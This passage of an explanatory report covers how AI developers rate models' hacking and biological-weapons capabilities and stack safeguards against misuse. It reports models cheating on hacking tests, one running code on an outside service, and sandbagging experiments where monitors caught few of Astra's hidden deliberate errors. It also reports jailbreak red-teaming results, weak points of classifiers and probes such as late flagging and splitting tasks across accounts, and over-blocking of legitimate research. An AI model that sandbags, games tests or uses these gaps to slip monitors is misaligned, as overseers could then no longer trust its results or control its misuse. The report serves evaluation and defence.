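These trials were stronger evidence for the Critical rating than any benchmark score, because Astra had to find the flaws itself in real products. The gap that OpenAI had hoped would favour defenders narrowed sharply, at least in the laboratory, between the release of Sol's card on July 9 and Astra's rating on September 1.

OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical when it released the model to selected customers in November. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. In the Linux kernel, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws and produced working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for Sol using the same testing system. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, but that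 independent verification remains limited. The Firefox result is easier to trust because Mozilla judged the severity itself and has released fixes for many of the flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. The model beat Astra on most security tasks, including ones that Astra attempted without refusing, so specialist training adds hacking skill. But Astra had already reached the Critical rating as a general-purpose model, so OpenAI could not have avoided that rating by leaving out the specialist training, unless Astra's own training included a lot of hacking practice.

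The rating also depends on which company assigns it. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported that the model could, on its own, find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. This seems close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, but Anthropic gave no formal rating because its policy has no cybersecurity threshold.

### How far a test result supports a rating

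Astra's 100% on ExploitBench shows that it has at least the skill the test requires, but the test is too easy to show how much more it has. OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used for the High threshold because they had also become too easy. Sol had scored 96.7% on one of them, a set of hacking puzzles.

Harder tests have problems too. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro couldn't reliably detect whether a model had found the right flaw, which limited the score any model could reach. The company replaced it with an AI model that checks the cause. Results can also change between reports. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%. In September, it reported 34 of 226, or 15%. The set of challenges had changed, and the version of Sol may have changed too, so comparing models within one report is safer than comparing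 them across two.

Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In its hacking tests, UK AISI saw attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples and 15% of GPT-5.5's. In one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. A test that checks only the answer would count some of this cheating as skill, so ExploitGym's second model checks how each exploit worked.

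Other scores understate a model's ability because the model refuses the tasks. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra refused all of them, even with the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders. Astra's result reflects its safeguards and doesn't show whether it could have done the tasks. To measure ability, a developer has to test a version that refuses less often.

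A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To see whether it could catch this, OpenAI told Sol and Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret.

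Those models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags when nobody asks it to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol an incentive to answer wrongly and saw no drop in its accuracy. Because sandbagging would make a model look weaker than it is, the possibility of it gives no reason to doubt Astra's Critical rating, but it weakens any finding that a model is safely below a threshold.

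The lack of active defenders has the opposite effect. Nobody in UK AISI's simulated network notices the intruder, disconnects a machine or changes a password. A model that completes all 32 steps there might be caught at the fifth step in a company with a well-run security team. But many organisations don't have one, and an attacker can choose to target those.

Tests on industrial equipment have similar limits. Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, put an OpenAI model on a mock power plant network and gave it very little information. According to a Dragos executive quoted by Help Net Security, the model distinguished the industrial equipment from the office computers and found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in engineering software. The flaws exposed settings that determine when circuit breakers trip. This is good evidence that the model can find weaknesses in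 unfamiliar industrial software, but it doesn't show that the model could shut down a working plant.

Irregular's findings are the most direct challenge to Astra's rating. The firm saw Astra exploit zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of these flaws let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges.

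That seems to contradict OpenAI's trials against a hardened browser and operating system. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, while Irregular's tests had no public internet connection. The word "hardened" is also used loosely. OpenAI's summary of Irregular's work doesn't define "fully hardened", and OpenAI's experts learned only after Astra's first success that some of the browser's protections were missing.

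In a disagreement like this, a success should usually count for more than a failure, because one working exploit chain proves that the model can build one. OpenAI also describes its results as only a lower bound on what Astra can do. But OpenAI's threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the expert trials covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to extrapolate from those trials, the V8 zero-days and Irregular's findings. The extrapolation seems reasonable, since the targets were very different from each other.

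### Coding as a step towards automated AI research

Coding skill also matters for a reason that has little to do with hacking. AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and finding out why experiments fail. A model that could do all of this might speed up the development of its successors, and the developer might then have less time to test each one.

OpenAI's framework covers this under AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if, compared with how the company's researchers worked in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

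OpenAI found Astra below High. In its most realistic test, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. That was better than Sol, but below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra could design and run the training of a frontier model, which involves far more equipment and many more decisions.

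Outside evaluators have also found this ability hard to measure. METR tried to estimate how long a software task Sol could complete on its own, but detected so much cheating that it didn't consider the result reliable. According to OpenAI, METR relied instead on other tests and OpenAI's incident reports, and judged that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

Anthropic puts more weight on whether AI has doubled the overall speed of its research. When it assessed Mythos Preview in April, it found that the model had improved more than the earlier trend predicted. It attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI speeding up the research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". By November, Anthropic had declared the threshold met.

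OpenAI's High level looks easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, yet OpenAI found Astra below it two months before Anthropic declared its own threshold met. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models are far ahead of OpenAI's, because the two companies assessed different things. OpenAI tested what one finished model could do, while Anthropic judged how fast its research was likely to go. A test of a finished model is easier for outsiders to repeat, but it can miss the combined effect of thousands of AI agents working inside a company. It is also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model hides its research skill and so appears to be below the threshold.

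Limiting who can buy a model does little to reduce this risk, because the people best placed to use it to automate AI research work for the developer.

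## How do developers judge whether a model helps make biological weapons?

Developers rely on indirect evidence, such as exam questions, simulated tasks, expert opinion and experiments with volunteers, because a direct test would require someone to make a biological weapon. Cybersecurity skills can be tested more directly. For example, OpenAI's experts could watch Astra break into a browser.

### What stands in for a direct test

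*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) argues that better study design can narrow this gap but never close it. Experts can estimate whether a written plan would work, but nobody is allowed to carry it out. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they recruit students and scientists, whose motives and persistence may be very different.

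Exam questions are the cheapest substitute. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses, so it tests troubleshooting as well as knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the best model beat 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. On the version that Anthropic uses, experts average 0.22 out of 1, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Mythos 5, scored 0.58.

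The test is no longer much use for judging which model is more dangerous, because strong models' scores now differ by about as much as a model's score can change when the test is run differently. When Anthropic updated its testing software, the score for Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and the score for Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Both models score far above the experts, so the change hardly matters for safety.

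Agent tasks are longer and require the model to plan complex virus work from beginning to end. A grader scores the whole plan. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two of these tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Another task tests whether a model can get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only 1 of 10 viruses. Anthropic plans to drop this test because its automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work in a living cell and reject some that might.

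In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a version of the model that rarely refuses, then rate that help. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. Nobody on these panels has yet given a model a 4. The chemists' disagreement shows how much a small panel's rating can depend on who is on it and how well they use the model.

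Anthropic also tests similar skills on a harmless problem. For its assessment of Mythos 5 in June, six biologists each worked with someone skilled at using language models. The teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

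Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Neither exercise included a team working without the model, so the graders could only estimate how much time it saved. The results are still a warning for the CB-2 threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace rare experts, because the generalists' plans were nearly as good as the specialists' or better.

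### Measuring uplift with novices

Tests of the model alone leave out the person using it, who may ask poor questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. Controlled trials include that person. Researchers randomly give some volunteers a model and others only the internet, then compare how many succeed. They can express uplift as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

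A ratio of 2 means that people with the model succeeded twice as often, and a ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. The ratio can also fall below 1. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. The core tasks, in order, were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the best models from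 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift is the ratio of these rates, about 0.79.

People in the model group were slightly less likely to succeed, but only nine people finished. Two more finishers there would have reversed the result, raising the ratio to about 1.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit.

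Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated afterwards that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers then used a statistical model to pool all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated an uplift of about 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the AI models may have made no difference, but the analysis gave an 85.5% chance that they helped. The same analysis estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the whole three-task core sequence, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.42 by itself for each step of a project, which would give nearly 2.9 for three steps.

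Other results suggest some benefit too. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These analyses mostly favor the model group, but they are weaker evidence than the main result because there were many of them and Hong and colleagues chose the pooled statistical model after seeing the data.

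In the trial, mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, and the results make an uplift above about 2.6 on a typical task unlikely. The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless, and it is weaker evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. The volunteers may also have used the models badly, since they had four hours of training and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

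### Other trials, and why they disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation on work done entirely at a computer and found a much larger benefit. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is about the same as the top of Hong's. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

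The results of the two trials can both be right because they measured different things. A model can correctly answer a question on a screen, but laboratory work also requires steady hands and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In Zhang's trial, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't get the most out of the models. A trial with ordinary users can therefore understate what a more practised user would achieve.

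According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial that recruits only beginners misses some of the people who would benefit most.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial of written plans at Amazon, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used a model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for those who used it to revise an earlier plan. The improvement was material for radiological plans but not for biological ones. Amazon added safety training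 and updated its filters, and the model was below the thresholds when the company retested it.

That is useful evidence about one unnamed model and people with very little training. But the rule is hard to satisfy because it requires both kinds of improvement. A model that helped people only when they planned from scratch would not have counted, even if it helped them a lot.

In November 2026, the developer of a model called Beam compared it with Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help in planning to make a dangerous virus. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because the trial was small, covered a single virus and had one participant whose result was far from the rest. A small trial can fail to find a significant difference even when a real one exists.

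Beam's trial also measures something different, because its comparison group had Kimi K3 instead of only the internet. The ratio shows how much Beam adds to what people can already download, so it would be 1 if both models helped equally, even if both were dangerous. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) warns about baselines that change as the available tools improve. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by measuring help for novices against the tools available in 2021.

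Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials and identified nine recurring problems. One is that a trial usually covers a single route to a weapon, so a negative result doesn't rule out uplift on other routes. Another is that the available models can change during a trial. In Hong's trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

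The time that trials with volunteers take is perhaps the most serious problem for release decisions. Hong's volunteers finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, the month Anthropic was assessing Opus 4.6. A developer can rerun an exam on a new model within days, but repeating a trial means recruiting a new group of people. Developers therefore have to judge a new model by combining quick, artificial tests of it with realistic trial results from an older model.

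### How the ratings moved

Developers began applying stricter safeguards as a precaution before results from any large laboratory trial were available. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the model had advised novices more effectively than earlier models in internal tests (Perrigo, 2025). Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to the decision, but note that earlier studies of this kind had sometimes included only 8 to 10 people.

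In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rated the agent High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Hong's trial in effect partly tested Anthropic's decision, because participants could use Opus 4 without its classifiers. It didn't find the large uplift that would have vindicated the company. But the trial would probably have missed a doubling, so it couldn't show that the precaution was unnecessary either. By the time the results appeared, newer models had replaced the ones tested.

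By June 2026, the concern had widened from amateurs to include experts. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, though it said it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear" judgement than for previous models. The company wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

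Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was too poor at generating ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to replace a scarce specialist in most fields. But a team that already has experts could use it to work faster and improve its chances of success. A model can therefore be dangerous when experts use it and still fall below the threshold meant to cover expert work. Anthropic put the biology block on Fable 5 because of this danger.

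Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, treating CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. It cited the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, unreliable estimates and errors that only an expert would catch. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to Mythos 5 or lower. Anthropic still kept the same biological safeguards for the public version, Fable 5.1.

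Developers can judge weaker models to be less dangerous. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, one of its less capable models, would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons.

Developers who add protections early have less reason to keep measuring what a model can do. Anthropic says once it has suitable protections in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. This saves effort, but the company may not gather the evidence it would need to relax a block that turned out to be too strict.

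### The case for doubt, and the reply

Sceptics can point out that more than 90% of Hong's volunteers did not finish the sequence, with or without a model, despite having eight weeks in a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. People learn practical skills by practising and by watching others, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for either. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and obtain the materials, which Hong's volunteers were given.

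Sceptics also argue that the information is already public. The internet-only group in Hong's trial did about as well as the group with models, and Gupta's trial found no material uplift in biology. If a determined person can find the same instructions with a search engine, blocking the model mostly inconveniences students and scientists.

These arguments are strong for beginners using the models of 2025, but weaker for trained people using newer models, because trained people already have some of the practical skill and can spot the errors. No one has shown that models can't help people get materials. Hong and colleagues left that step out of the trial, so its results don't show whether models help with it.

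The main reply to the sceptics is that an uplift that looks modest in a trial can matter a great deal, because the worst outcome would be so bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an amateur causes an outbreak that kills a million people. A 1.4-fold uplift would raise the chance to 1.4 in 1,000, which adds 400 expected deaths a year.

The same calculation can also support the sceptics' case. If the starting chance is 1 in a million, the added harm is less than half an expected death a year, and a block that slows medical research could easily do more harm than that. Much of the disagreement is about the starting chance, and uplift trials can't settle it because they measure only how much a model multiplies that chance.

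Safeguards that are too strict are also easier to correct than ones that are too weak, because a developer can lift a block later, whereas an outbreak can't be undone. This is a good reason to start with strict safeguards but a weaker reason to keep them for years, because by then the developer has had time to learn more and the burden on scientists has grown.

### Why biology and hacking get different blocks

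Developers can test a model's hacking skill more directly than its ability to help make biological weapons, so they are more likely to act on suspicion in biology. Harm from hacking also tends to show sooner. Stolen money or a computer system that stops working gets noticed quickly, though some intruders stay hidden for months. People infected with a new disease may pass it on before they feel ill, and doctors may mistake the first cases for a natural outbreak. Hacking attempts are also common because they can make money, so a developer can adjust its filters based on the misuse it sees. It can't responsibly wait for a biological attack before adjusting its filters for biology.

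Defenders can often fix software flaws. Mozilla fixed many of the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found, and a browser can install such fixes automatically. A model that finds flaws therefore directly helps the people who protect software, though old machines in hospitals and factories may go years without updates. People can't be protected from disease in the same way. Even a fast vaccine programme takes months, and then people have to receive the vaccine.

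A broad block on biology also costs a developer less revenue than a broad block on coding would, because far fewer people need detailed help with virus research than with programming.

Developers can at least roughly separate finding a software flaw from exploiting it. It is harder to draw such a line around advice on viruses, where gene therapy and weapons work overlap. Anthropic's settings for Fable 5.1 reflect this difference. Any user may ask the model to search source code for flaws, although the classifiers still block riskier hacking work. The company kept its restrictions on a whole area of advanced biology research.

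## How can a model be sold widely with some skills blocked?

A developer can sell a model widely and still restrict a dangerous skill by using several safeguards, so that one may catch a request that another missed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth". Every safeguard misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, and much of the design work is deciding which mistakes do less harm.

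### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer asks a model for a working exploit for a flaw in an email server. The customer might be a criminal, or might run the server and want to know how urgent the repair is.

The earliest safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered Fable 5's data, and OpenAI says it filtered Astra's, partly to reduce personal information. Neither company's summary of its training data mentions weapons or hacking, so it is unclear how much they rely on this safeguard.

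Leaving material out of the training data probably wouldn't stop the exploit request. A model that understands programming well can often work out an attack it has never read about, and a model with web access can look things up. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, removing hacking knowledge from one would also take it away from the defenders who use the other.

The next layer is the model's own training to refuse. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, without outer safeguards, on single requests that clearly broke its rules, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. About 97% of the responses were harmless. The model refused only 0.03% of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. But a model trained this way still can't verify who is asking, so it can't check a customer's claim to own the email server. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims somewhat more readily than Claude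 Opus 5 does.

If the model doesn't refuse, a classifier may still block the request or the answer. OpenAI uses two in sequence. A fast one checks whether a conversation touches on the restricted areas of biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower model classifies the risk and blocks high-risk answers. The first step is the weak point, because the slower model never checks requests that the fast classifier misses.

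Anthropic sorts hacking requests to Fable 5 into four groups to decide what its classifiers should block. It aims to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and all high-risk dual use, which includes writing exploits. It blocks a large share of low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and tries to allow benign work such as debugging. The email server request is high-risk dual use, so Fable 5 should block it whoever is asking. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work every day, but says it will keep blocking it until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

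Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, a classifier can slightly underestimate how dangerous a request is and still block it. A minor jailbreak may also unlock only requests within the margin, where the answers are unlikely to do harm.

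Some classifiers use the model's internal activity as well as its words. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A developer can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise the patterns that tend to appear when the model is working on something like an exploit. On Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic for hacking and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block. OpenAI uses a similar method on Astra for higher-risk uses. When the activations look dangerous, the system pauses the answer, checks whether the content is harmful, and blocks it or lets it continue.

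A probe can miss patterns absent from its training examples, and it may react late. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, or rounds of work. An attacker might be able to use some of the work done before the flag.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes another layer, a stricter refusal setting that the company trained into Astra for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. With the setting on, Astra refuses most of the dual-use hacking requests it would fulfill for an ordinary customer. The setting does little to stop misuse from a new account with no history or one stolen from a trusted user.

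If the exploit gets through all of this, the developer may still find out later. OpenAI's monitoring can send an account for a deeper automated review, and sometimes a person reviews it too. Reviewers can spot a pattern that isn't visible in any single request, but by then the attack may be over. They also need records to review. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention until the company finishes a system that keeps records in storage the customer controls. In the meantime, Anthropic presumably has less to review.

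As a last step, OpenAI may cut off an account's access to advanced hacking or biology help, suspend the account or ban it. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's programming interface can label each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. A banned person may still return under another name.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent requests. In an invented example, a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones would flag 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 innocent ones.

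The filter catches 95 of the 100 malicious requests. It also flags 1% of the roughly 10 million innocent requests, or about 100,000, so only about one in 1,050 flagged requests is malicious.

Improving the catch rate barely changes this. A filter that caught 99% would find four more malicious requests and flag just as many innocent ones. It helps much more to reduce the false flags or to add a second check that looks only at what the first one flagged. Suppose the second check also recognises 95% of malicious requests:

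| Arrangement | Malicious requests caught, out of 100 | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| One filter, wrongly flagging 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Second check that upholds 1% of the false flags | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Second check that upholds 20% of the false flags | 90 | 20,000 | 1 in 223 |

The second check reads only about 1% of the traffic, so the developer can use a slower and more careful model for it. The drawback is that five more malicious requests get through.

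The last two rows differ because two checks may make the same mistakes. If both tend to flag any mention of a virus, the second will confirm many of the first one's false flags. A trick that gets past one check may also get past the next. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap in biology by training Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers.

Account history can help too. Suppose each account sends ten requests, and ten accounts send all 100 malicious ones. The developer reviews only accounts with at least three flags from the first filter. An innocent account has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of getting that many, so the developer would review about 114 of the roughly one million innocent accounts and almost certainly all ten malicious ones. A small team could review those 124 accounts but not 100,000 separate flags.

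This calculation assumes that false flags fall at random, but in practice they don't. A virologist or a security tester might trigger the filter every day and look worse than a careful criminal. An attacker who sends one request from each of 100 accounts will never reach three flags on any of them. Account history is therefore better for deciding whom to investigate than for banning people automatically.

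### What happens to a flagged request

When most flags are false, how a flag affects the customer matters a lot. When Fable 5 launched, if a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user. Opus 4.8 was an older, weaker model already on general sale. Anthropic said this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

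With rerouting, someone who asks an innocent biology question gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, instead of a refusal. Because each false alarm does less harm to customers, Anthropic could set a wider safety margin than with refusals alone.

The design depends on the weaker model being safe enough to sell, because rerouting restricts access to the new model's extra skill but doesn't reduce the older model's risks. A rerouted attacker gets no more help than any Opus 4.8 customer could already get, but that help can still be useful to them. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker got Opus 4.8, with its normal safeguards on, to complete 57% of a set of hacking tasks.

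The fallback model also changes over time, and by August 2026 it was Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5, but Fable 5's underlying model scores about the same as Opus 5 on the Virology Capabilities Test. The gap must therefore lie in other skills. Each time Anthropic changes the fallback, it has to reassess whether the gap is wide enough.

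In independent tests, Fable 5 scored lower when its safeguards intervened. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, it passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The combined score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks, a much larger share than Anthropic reported for ordinary sessions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from about 93% to 56%. The size of that drop suggests that blocked questions counted as wrong answers. This can easily happen in Anthropic's programming interface, which blocks a flagged request and returns a reason unless the customer has set up a fallback.

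Rerouting works less well for an agent, a model that carries out a long task by taking many actions. If a classifier triggers halfway through, the weaker model may not be able to finish the task. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may slow, pause or stop a task instead of rerouting it, even when the work is legitimate and has little to do with security. Stopping is more disruptive than rerouting, but it is safer when the next action could damage a real system, because a weaker model might take that action too.

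Anthropic originally planned to keep serving Fable 5 to people using it to develop rival frontier models, but to make it less effective without telling them (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after launch, it replaced the plan with one that visibly switched these users to an Opus model. This was an improvement, because customers who unknowingly get a weakened answer can't tell a safeguard from an ordinary mistake and have no reason to appeal. However, a visible block shows attackers which attempts have failed.

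Rerouting also let Anthropic release Fable 5 before its biology classifier was precise. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. After the launch, the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. By August, biology-related switches had fallen by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how much it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether reducing false alarms also weakened protection.

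### When no single step looks dangerous

An attacker can ask for help with each debugging step that leads to an exploit, rather than for the exploit itself, so that each request looks like ordinary programming. Agents make the problem worse because they take hundreds of small actions, and a filter that checks each action separately may have nothing dangerous to flag.

A filter that reads the whole conversation has a better chance of catching a harmful task split into pieces. 10a Labs, one of the firms that tested Fable 5's safeguards for Anthropic, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past them and failed. It found that the classifiers responded to the broader pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. The model itself can also respond to the pattern. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, and Mythos 5 refused the later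 parts because of what the earlier ones already added up to.

An attacker who is blocked in one conversation can start another. OpenAI assumes that people will combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, so it assesses the risk of the whole operation as well as that of each answer. For users it considers high risk, it has given Astra's monitors more context from outside the current conversation. A monitor might then connect a user's question about a crash with a request days later to make the crash more reliable.

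This only works if the developer can link the conversations. Some requests through OpenAI's programming interface carry no information that links them, which limits the company's separate monitor for misaligned actions. An attacker can also use several accounts, or use a different company's model for one step. Linking more conversations would catch more of these attempts, but developers would have to keep and compare more of their customers' private work.

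### How well the blocks hold up

In OpenAI's best-known result, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the models alone, without classifiers or other safeguards around them. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol), so Astra's improvement on these prompts is unlikely to be due to chance.

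The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol. OpenAI used AI attackers to write prompts that would defeat its past models, so those models were bound to do badly. Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. Astra had also trained against some of the same attackers. To test whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks too, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

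Real attacks could succeed more or less often than the 8.5% implied by the 91.5% result. The outer layers would stop some of the attempts that got past the model, but real attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, ten attempts would give the attacker about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI ran a separate test of repeated attempts, in which attackers adapt over several messages and the model passes only if every attempt fails. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

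With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

Fable 5's results depend heavily on who attacked it and how. In an easier test, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single hacking requests, and none worked. A harder test used an automated attacker that could work for up to 400 turns, back up whenever the safeguards blocked it, and break a task into smaller pieces. The attacker had completed 57% of tasks with Opus 4.8 but completed 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier Opus models could usually do, so the low score reflects the safeguards and not a lack of skill.

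Anthropic also paid people to try to break the safeguards in a contest run with the security firm Gray Swan. The public part drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. Two people found narrow jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. But the public contest used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5, and contestants couldn't automate their attacks or back up after a block, as a serious attacker could.

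Government testers at UK AISI got further, developing a jailbreak within a few hours that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete a whole long task reliably. It was still testing when the model went on sale, and it cautioned that the time it took is not a fair measure of how strong the safeguards are. Trajectory Labs got a model with nearly the same safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version.

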